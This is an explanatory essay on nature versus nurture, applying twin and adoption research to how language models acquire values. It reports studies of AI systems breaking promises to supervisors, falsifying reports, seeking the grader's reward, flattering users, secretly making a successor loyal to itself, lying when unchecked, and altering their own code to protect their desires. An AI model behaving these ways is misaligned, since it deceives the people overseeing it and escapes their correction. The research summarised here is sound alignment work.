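Evidence that the books changed students' behaviour was mixed. Some of the change was in beliefs about facts, such as how China's institutions work, and a student can revise those without changing what they want from a government. Students at the country's most selective university may also have studied the textbooks unusually hard. Still, as in the invented country with one religion, a twin study within one province would have missed the whole effect.

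### Schooling and authoritarianism in Norwegian twins

People with more education tend to be less authoritarian, but researchers can't randomly send people to university to find out why. Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, instead compared 1,264 Norwegian twins. Identical twins share their genes and childhood home, so if schooling itself contributes to the link, the twin who stayed longer in education should on average be less authoritarian than the other.

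Genes accounted for 25 per cent of the covariance between education and authoritarianism, a measure of how far the two vary together, and the environment that twins share accounted for 47 per cent. The other 28 per cent remained after the researchers had allowed for both. These are shares of the link between the two traits, not of authoritarianism itself. If the correlation were −0.40, for example, the remaining 28 per cent would be about −0.11, so a person with one standard deviation more education would be about 0.11 standard deviations less authoritarian.

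Something other than schooling could explain that remainder, such as an illness or an unusual friend that kept one twin out of university and also made that twin more authoritarian. But educated twins may pass some of their new views on to their co-twins, which would make the difference smaller than the true effect. Petrova adds that the genetic part was not statistically significant, and that all the twins were between 55 and 70. Any effect of schooling in this group has therefore lasted for decades, but today's university students may respond differently.

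About a third of the shared-environment part was associated with how well-off the twins remembered their families being. The twins' status as adults did not explain the remaining link between education and authoritarianism, which counts against the theory that education reduces authoritarianism by making people more secure. The researchers did not know what the twins had studied, so they couldn't test whether studying history, for example, has more effect than studying engineering.

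### Which effects lasted, and how far they went

The programmes that changed people's values gave them months or years of contact with a mentor, teacher or therapist who was not a parent. Most of these results are consistent with Harris's view. But a mentor is not a peer group, so she would not have predicted that a single student visiting once a week could change someone's values.

A shift in the average can also leave most differences between individuals in place. With an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen mentored child would be more prosocial than one from the control group only about 57 per cent of the time. If half the children in a city had mentors, the programme would account for about 1.5 per cent of the variance in prosociality (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.016), so the trait's heritability could stay almost the same.

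The contrast between therapy alone and therapy with cash in Liberia suggests that effects are more likely to last if people can practise what they learned in ordinary life. The reversal in American opinion on gay rights fits this explanation if many people had changed their answer because of what political leaders said and had little reason of their own to keep it. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by checking whether people who changed back were less likely to have gay friends or relatives than those who did not.

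## Which limits on human upbringing apply to AI training

Caregivers, mentors, teachers and therapists don't have to instil a desire for company, food and respect, because people evolved to have it. AI developers begin with much less, and it isn't obvious which moment in development to compare with birth.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) divides the development of these models into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent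 calculates how a small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It will probably continue a sermon with more sermon and a string of insults with more insults. In fine-tuning, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, or by rewarding the answers that people or another program prefer. For example, when a user asks for an opinion of a bad poem, developers might reward replies that are both honest and tactful.

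### What counts as an AI system's inheritance

One candidate for a model's equivalent of genes is its architecture (the layout of the network) together with its learning rule. On this view, a new model inherits almost nothing that resembles a value, and pretraining is its childhood. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) contrasts a child, who is born with expectations about what any language can be like, with a language model, which starts with none and learns from about a million times as much language. The researchers tried to supply such expectations by training a network on artificial languages. They used a new language for every sequence, so the network could not memorise any of them and had to learn how to learn a new one. Designers may therefore be able to use training to give a model what a child gets from its genes.

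Another candidate is the base model, the system's prior when fine-tuning begins. *Inherited Weights* (2026) treats models that share a pretrained ancestor as a family whose inherited traits include opinions and cultural defaults. Fine-tuning usually changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights, but this can still change behaviour greatly.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a model knowledge and ability before training by reward begins. In his 2025 interview with Karpathy, *AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, whereas a model's weights are comparable to the finished brain. Karpathy agreed that the difference was real, but said that during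 pretraining a model both picks up facts and develops general ways of learning from whatever input it is given.

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals pass on little of what they learn in a lifetime to the next generation, while a model carries the results of pretraining into fine-tuning. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, researchers imitated evolution more closely by selecting networks' starting weights according to how well each network performed after a period of learning. The selected networks then learned quite differently from networks trained by gradient descent alone.

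Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that he doubts pretraining has any human counterpart. He said it is meant to do the work of both evolution and childhood, but uses vastly more data than any child gets.

The reward function is a third candidate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, much like a network with random starting weights, and a mostly hardwired part that sets goals and rewards. In an AI system, the program that scores its answers corresponds to the hardwired part. Designers choose that program, but it is often a language model too, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that such models carry biases from their own pretraining.

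| Treated as inheritance | Treated as upbringing | What follows for values |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and learning rule | All training, including pretraining | Upbringing supplies nearly all of them |
| Base model | Fine-tuning | Many dispositions are already there, and fine-tuning may have to work against them |
| Program that scores the answers | Whatever the model reads and does in training | Designers choose the inheritance, so far as they can specify what they want |

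Someone who says that training determines an AI's values and someone who says that the AI inherits them may agree on every fact and differ only in what they count as inherited. For a developer who has to fine-tune a model that has unwanted dispositions, it is most useful to count the base model as the inheritance, because the developer has to start from it.

### Would a loving home make an AI kind?

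Kind but firm parents usually end up with reasonably kind children, and people have often proposed raising an AI the same way. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, called this the detached lever fallacy, after a story in which a captain takes a lever from an alien ship and expects it to work on his own ship. Loving treatment is like the lever because it makes a child kind only by acting on inherited machinery. We overlook that machinery because nearly every child has it, while treatment varies from home to home.

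In a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky explained the point with the example of animals that grow a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold is only part of the cause, because the animal also needs everything required to grow a thick coat, a way to sense the cold, and a link between sensing it and growing the coat. It therefore needs more built-in machinery than an animal whose coat is always thick, and putting a different species out in the cold may not thicken its fur.

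In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes quotes the 2008 essay. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at most mental work.) In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky concludes that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than making it become nice only if its parents are kind. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want that after a happy childhood.

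Yudkowsky was picturing programmers who write such responses line by line. A base model learns its responses from text, including many descriptions of people who repay kindness, so it may well have learned responses that kind treatment could bring out. But the text also describes people who exploit kindness. The argument therefore shows that success with children is poor evidence that good treatment would work with a language model, but not that it would fail.

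Scott Viteri took the opposite side in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), arguing that nurture matters more than nature once an AI is capable enough. By nurture he meant the training data and procedure, and by nature he meant transistors, gradient descent and the transformer, the network design behind most language models. He pointed out that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a model will say about it than studying the model's weights.

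Viteri also argued that minds that work well tend to be alike. Accurate image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. Since values consist of concepts, he expected values to converge too. He thought that octopuses that invented transformers would have reasonably human values, because they would first have needed factories, trade and cooperation on an enormous scale. The weak point is the step from cooperation to human values. Viteri granted that one could imagine a civilisation that cooperates superbly in order to make paperclips, and left his answer for a later post. He did not find the argument reassuring in the short run, because he expected AI to become smart before it became wise.

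Byrnes replied in the comments that everything depends on what the family is raising, since a loving home has no effect on a rock. Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI, so Byrnes suggested a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board and then plays against itself for ten years. It would have the same home as a child but learn only chess. Viteri thought this program barely counted as an AI, because it would cope badly in most surroundings. Byrnes considered that circular, because defining AI to include only human-like systems already assumes much of what those systems are like.

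Byrnes's other examples concern motivation. Most children play together because they want to. If an AI also wants to play, its designers have somehow given it that drive, and if it doesn't, it isn't having a human childhood. A model that learned only by predicting what happens in a household would say "I'm hungry" when other people would be likely to say it. It would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal wouldn't improve its predictions. Byrnes also expected that an exact artificial copy of a sociopath's brain would become a sociopath even if it grew up with a loving family and went to school.

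Viteri agreed about the sociopath and weakened his claim. He now proposed only that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. He did not know what that level was, and said that "matters more" still needed a precise meaning. Byrnes doubted that competence would help, because cruel people can be extremely competent.

If kindness takes both suitable machinery and suitable experience, we can't say how much of it comes from each, as Lewontin illustrated with bricks and mortar. We can only compare what happens when one of them varies, so whether nature or nurture "matters more" depends on the comparison. Nature accounts for all the differences among a rock, a chess program and a child in the same home. Nurture accounts for nearly all the differences between two transformers of the same design if one is trained on scientific papers and the other on abusive forum posts. Viteri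 was mostly thinking about models like these transformers, and Byrnes about the whole range of machines that somebody might build.

### How AI designers differ from parents

| | Parents | AI designers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reward | They decide when to praise, but the child's nervous system determines whether praise is rewarding | They write or train the program that gives the reward |
| Amount of feedback | Perhaps a few rewards a day, along with talk and example | A correction for every token in pretraining, but often one score for a whole task in later training |
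| Means of change | What the child sees, hears and feels | Direct adjustment of the weights |
| Second attempts | None with the same child | They can return to a saved copy and try something else |
| Social drives | Children inherit drives much like their parents' own | They can't take any for granted |
| View of motives | They guess from behaviour, helped by being human themselves | They guess from behaviour and a partial understanding of the weights |
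| Afterwards | The child leaves home and goes on learning | A model with fixed weights stays as it is, while one that goes on learning may drift |

The computer scientist Alan Turing (1950) anticipated parts of this comparison when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and then educating it. He likened the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped experimenters would work faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

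Turing also saw that reward is a slow way to teach. If a teacher has no other means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Parents who praise a daughter three times a day for 18 years praise her about 20,000 times. If each act of praise carries one yes-or-no signal, she receives about 2.5 kilobytes of information, roughly a page of text. Parents can also talk to her, and Turing thought that a machine would likewise need "unemotional" channels of communication.

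Pretraining gives a model trillions of corrections. But designers who train a model by reward can face the same shortage of feedback as parents. As Sutskever explained to Patel, a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and then get a single grade, which the training procedure applies to every step. If the model reached the right answer partly by cheating, the grade reinforces the cheating too.

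Pope and Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control, partly because trainers can adjust the network directly. Byrnes objected in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose* that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain may still not have overwritten it after millions of thoughts. A commenter asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

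A desire that never affects behaviour is hard to train away because gradient descent adjusts weights according to how they affect the score. Suppose a model would lie about its mistakes only when it was sure nobody could check, and developers can check every answer in training. The tendency to lie then never affects a score, so training puts no direct pressure on it. It might still disappear, because changes made for other reasons can alter the same weights, but the developers couldn't count on that.

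### Drives and motives that designers can't take for granted

Like Turner, Sutskever doubts that evolution could make people care about their social standing by tying that concern to a fixed location in the brain. He pointed out to Patel that children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Yet even people with severe emotional problems tend to care what others think of them, and he finds it mysterious how evolution produced this concern.

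Twin studies can't detect a drive that everyone inherits. The children in the adoption studies and the mentoring programme very likely already cared about other people's approval, so those results show what a better home or a mentor can do for children who have that drive. An AI system may lack it. A base model has learned how people who want approval talk and act, but that doesn't settle whether approval would affect it as it affects a child.

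Byrnes would therefore start with the drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he considers a future AI that learns the way a brain does, and suggests good values would require suitable innate social instincts as well as suitable life experience. Researchers would have to work out how human social instincts work, then build an edited version into the AI, perhaps with more compassion and less spite. He doubts they would get all the details right.

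Even with those instincts, an AI might be impractical to raise in a human family. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but a thousand hours of live conversation would still take six weeks, unless many copies talked to different people at once and pooled what they learned. Byrnes suggests the AI might learn mostly by watching videos, which designers can speed up. Designers might also be able to choose whom it admires, which parents can only try to influence.

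He also expects such an AI to keep learning after its release. In the long run, its reward function and the real world would shape it more than its early training, much as he thinks adults outgrow their parents' influence. Early training could still matter a lot if the AI did something irreversible before its desires had time to change, or altered its own code to protect the desires it started with.

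Judging motives is hard with any learner. Developers usually score what a model writes or does, so a model that admits a mistake because it gives priority to honesty would get the same score as one that admits it because graders have rewarded admissions. Inspecting the network could help tell them apart, but Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* treats access to the weights as a reason for hope, but describes a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them.

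### Building values in from the start

Aydin and colleagues argue that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning in pretraining, along with whatever values the text happens to contain. They think fine-tuning then adds the intended values only superficially, and that this is why users can so easily talk a model out of its rules. They would rather give a base model good dispositions than correct bad ones later, so they propose rewriting the pretraining text to convey values from the first token, which they call "model raising".

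Much of the rewriting concerns point of view. Ordinary pretraining text comes from countless authors, so a base model can imitate any of them and has no settled character. Aydin and colleagues would present all of it as the experience of a single "I". For example, before the text of *Moby Dick*, the model would read that "I" am starting the book today. It might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about caring for the land. The text would run from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty early and ethical dilemmas from journalism or medicine much later. Existing language models would do the rewriting, because there is too much text for people to rewrite.

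The proposal has drawbacks, some of which its authors acknowledge. Developers would have to settle on a set of values at the start, and the base model would be harder to adapt to other purposes. If values became that hard to remove, any mistakes in them would be equally hard to remove, including those introduced by the models that rewrote the text.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiment, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to their comparison with children. A girl may take her grandfather's lesson to heart because she loves him. A model that learns to predict their conversation learns that the character called "I" agrees with him. If the model then plays that character consistently, it may behave well without anything like the girl's love. Aydin and colleagues leave open whether the result would be a person or only a stable simulation. Belyaev's foxes may be a better comparison than the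 grandfather's lesson. Belyaev got tame foxes by changing what the kits were born with, and model raising would similarly change what a model brings to fine-tuning.

### Why human heritability gives no figure for AI

Heritability describes differences within one group of people, not how strongly a learner resists training, so a figure such as 0.40 can't be used to draw conclusions about a different kind of learner. Researchers could calculate a similar ratio for AI models, but a developer would learn little from it, as an invented example shows. Two companies each fine-tune the same two base models, and researchers score the four resulting models out of 100 for candour.

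| | Company X's fine-tuning | Company Y's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60 | 70 |
| Base model B | 40 | 50 |

The choice of base model accounts for 100 units of variance and the choice of company for 25, so "heritability" is 100/125, or 0.80. If Company Y's method had raised scores by 40 points more than Company X's, instead of 10, the choice of company would have accounted for 400 units and heritability would have been 100/500, or 0.20. If the researchers had studied only base model A, heritability would have been zero, however much pretraining had contributed to the model's candour.

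AI researchers can draw up the norm of reaction that Lewontin wanted, because they can train the same saved model in different ways, starting afresh as often as they like. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes a related method called controlled rearing, in which researchers train models on specially constructed text to see what the models learn from it. The idea comes from experiments that control what newborn chicks see.

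Byrnes draws a similar conclusion about evidence from humans in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. If an AI were like a person in every respect, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people. Since it won't be, we need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce values, and then work out what a different combination would produce.

Some of the limits on parents may not apply to AI designers. Designers control far more of a model's rewards than parents do of a child's, and a model with fixed weights can't relearn its habits in a new environment, as a person might after moving away from home.

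Other lessons from people and animals don't depend on the numbers. A change of foster mother made rat pups calmer but didn't tame aggressive foxes, so a method that works on one base model needs testing again on the next. Toddlers who had been given toys for helping helped less once the toys stopped, which is a reason to check how a model behaves when nobody is scoring it. A new fine-tuning method may also shift a disposition that every existing method has failed to change.

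AI companies may also face the problem of the invented country with one religion. If they all pretrain their models on much the same internet text, researchers will learn little about how that text shaped the models by comparing them with each other. To find out, they would have to train a model on something else.

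## Experiments on where trained AI models get their values

Pretraining a large model on different text is expensive, so researchers more often take base models that already differ and swap their fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, and it closely resembles cross-fostering. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own usual set of example requests and answers. They trained each model separately on its own set and on the other's. They trained each combination three times because chance differences, such as the order of the examples, can affect the result.

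The researchers measured cognitive biases rather than values. One such bias is recommending more spending on a project when the question first mentions a high figure. They tested 32 biases, scoring each from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to bring out the bias. They chose T5 and OLMo because ordinary fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On the preference for certain outcomes over gambles, for example, T5 scored 0.17 and OLMo −0.13. On the biases where the two differed in direction, most of the fine-tuned models kept the direction typical of their base model, whichever examples they learned from.

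Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was about 11 per cent smaller if they shared a base, and about 4 per cent smaller if they shared fine-tuning data. Models with the same base still differed a good deal. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

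### Why the base model's share depends on the fine-tuning

The base model's share of the variance depends on how much the fine-tuning varies. Suppose base model A scores 0.70 for honesty after fine-tuning on one dataset and 0.60 after another, while base model B scores 0.40 and 0.30. The choice of base model then explains 90 per cent of the variance. If a dataset with a stronger effect replaces the second, so that A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.00, the base model's share falls to 36 per cent, even though the base models are unchanged and A still scores 0.30 higher than B.

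Both of the collections that Itzhak and colleagues used for fine-tuning teach a model to follow instructions in general, and neither aims to remove biases. Their result shows that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a base model's pattern of bias in place, but they did not test whether fine-tuning aimed at those biases would change it. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which may explain some of what the researchers attribute to pretraining.

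### Which stage sets a model's expressed opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to measuring values. They followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through fine-tuning and regularly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics. One question was whether to stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In Schwartz's terms, these answers express attitudes rather than values, and the study covers only what the models wrote.

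Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage changed the models' opinions quickly. The examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a collection of machine-written examples, neither of which was compiled to teach opinions. When one Llama model learned from WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and it came close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, it became 15 points more supportive of immigration. The researchers estimated that 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

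In the next stage, preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report that two popular collections of such pairs changed the models' opinions very little. This understates some of their own results, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. But the changes were usually smaller, probably because, as the researchers found, the better and worse answers in these collections mostly differ in style and seldom in opinion.

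To test this explanation, the researchers wrote new pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer in favour of something and the other against it. When the supportive answers were marked as better, a common method called direct preference optimisation made a Llama model much more supportive of immigration. When the opposing answers were marked as better, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, PPO, hardly moved the model in either direction, because it penalises departures from the model's earlier answers. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. How far preference training can move an opinion therefore depends on the examples and the method.

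These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the base model mattered most. Itzhak and colleagues asked which models ended up alike, while Bhatia and colleagues measured how far each model moved. If fine-tuning made every model 38 points more neutral, the differences between base models would not change. Similarly, Americans' average opinion of same-sex relationships could change while the heritability of those opinions stayed the same. Bhatia and colleagues did not try to measure how much pretraining contributed.

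### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

Caplan thinks children return to their original shape once the pressure on them ends. Similarly, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a fine-tuned language model to the behaviour it had after pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

In one experiment, researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 desirable examples, either positive film reviews or safe replies to users, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more desirable examples did better at first, but they deteriorated faster under the opposite training and ended up worse than the others. Performance initially fell more steeply in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

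Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing a model's training data to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as the stiffer springs. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, they predict that

(size of a dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset) = the same amount for every dataset.

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a disturbance that worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 1 unit should worsen its fit to the fine-tuning data by 1,000 units. That would explain why a little bad data can undo a lot of careful fine-tuning. However, the proof assumes the model learned from all the data together, whereas real models learn in stages.

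The experiment with opposite examples is weak evidence of drift. Caplan's plastic returns to its shape when someone lets go of it, but the researchers pushed the models in the opposite direction by training them on unsafe examples. This would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to return to an earlier state.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers saved three versions of a model during ordinary fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. In every comparison, the training error was lower when the model moved back towards its earlier state. Some differences were large (0.167 against 0.235) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier answers may have been easier to predict. Ji and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training,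 which fits their theory better than the results with unsafe data do.

These results describe how models answer after further training, so they matter mainly to developers who keep training a model or let customers fine-tune it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change much more than its examples cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a case that they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how their model, fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws, began to give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about subjects such as power and social views. It could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards. Other researchers got similar results by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme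 sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and training a very small set of added weights was enough to produce it.

One possible explanation for this carry-over is that the base model has learned from its pretraining text how careless or malicious people write, and the flawed code makes it imitate such people more generally. If so, the effect would depend on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. After the narrow fine-tuning, a model may answer one question badly and another well. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This doesn't prove that the earlier activity caused the later answers, but it suggests that the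 starting model influences which answers become misaligned.

Traits may also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed one model to be obsessed with cats while it continued lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats, although the training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

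If this happens only between models with a common origin, it resembles inheritance more than teaching. A human reader learns nothing about cats from a list of numbers, but training on the list could push the second model's weights towards the first's if the two networks started out nearly the same. The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Outside researchers can't easily check this for the GPT models, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. A preference for cats is also very different from a value, and these experiments measured it only in the models' answers.

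### Changing the pretraining text

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different text but rejected the idea as too expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion weights, which were small enough to be affordable. They wanted to know whether the many stories and articles about dangerous AI in a model's pretraining text make it behave worse.

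Researchers trained four base models of the same design. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

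They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Some scenarios were drawn from articles, and the invented documents covered similar situations. Others were drawn from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for these so that they could check whether any effect went beyond the situations the models had read about. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

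| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the model learned about the temptation together with the reason for resisting it. The model improved in the textbook scenarios, so it had probably not just memorised the right choices.

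All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one given good examples. The effect of pretraining therefore lasted through at least this amount of fine-tuning. But only a small part of the fine-tuning data concerned safety, and most of that covered other risks, such as helping users to do harm. The fine-tuning also included no reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning aimed at these scenarios might have narrowed the gap. Oddly, the model given bad examples also did better after fine-tuning than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that learning about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

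This experiment supports part of the "model raising" proposal by Aydin and colleagues, who want pretraining text to convey good values from the first token. It supports the use of such text more than the need to start that early. After fine-tuning, adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The rate of bad choices was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent. Developers could therefore add the examples to an existing base model instead of training a new one. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in tests of general ability.

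The experiment measured answers to two-option questions, and the models were too weak to carry out most of the actions the questions described. The prompts cast the model as an AI assistant, so a low score may mean only that it had learned to expect assistants in stories to behave well. The good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful data.

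### What models learn from a grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model behaves well only because its grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether the model's behaviour changed too.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a large collection of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One collection described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other swapped these preferences. If both copies behave as their documents say the grader wants, the researchers call the model reward-seeking. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

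The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leaders. It usually identified the right target, but was less successful with the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

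| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the two conditions shows how much the late version's good conduct depended on the grader. It kept its promise 91 per cent of the time in one condition, and that result alone might have made it seem trustworthy. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

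The researchers also tested preferences that hardly matter, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones. When the documents instead described a conflict between users, company leaders and European law, the results changed much less during training, so the late versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and less certain in the other two.

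Models trained to cheat on their tests were even more sensitive to the grader. On one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in a Kimi model.

This experiment comes closest of all to measuring something deeper than answers or conduct, because it tests what the conduct depends on. It can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used.

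### How rewards spread traits that nobody rewarded

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the grader never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = (covariance of the trait with reward) / (average reward).

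Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The grader rewards confidence and ignores flattery, but the flattering answers happen to be more confident, so they receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others receive 0.4. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 60 per cent. After three such rounds the share is 77 per cent.

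The paper includes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality. As the equation predicts, traits became more common if they tended to accompany high quality and rarer if they tended to accompany low quality.

The result of this process depends heavily on the starting point. If only 1 per cent of the answers had been flattering at first, three rounds would have raised the share to 3.3 per cent. If none had been, there would have been none for reward to reinforce. Geodesic Research, the group behind the pretraining experiment, uses *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* to study these "rich-get-richer" effects. These effects give developers a reason to care about a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning begins, even if fine-tuning could change them later.

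However, a low starting rate may not be enough protection. *Physics of RL* uses another simplified model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. A trick that works on one kind of task is practised only on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. In this model, with enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This might help explain the results for o3, but it is a hypothesis from a mathematical model, not a finding about o3's training.

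Researchers are now trying to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This method aims to identify which pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against each symptom. The team has tested it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

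### Repairing known faults

Developers can correct a fault more easily when they can define and measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single processor, looked at the scores and tried again.

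For all ten faults, models trained with the agents' leading method did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke the fault, the trained models nearly always did better than the untrained ones. The training therefore carried over to new questions and, in the simulated conversations, to something closer to actual behaviour. Improving on several tests at once seems to have been important, since methods the agents developed with only one test did not generalise.

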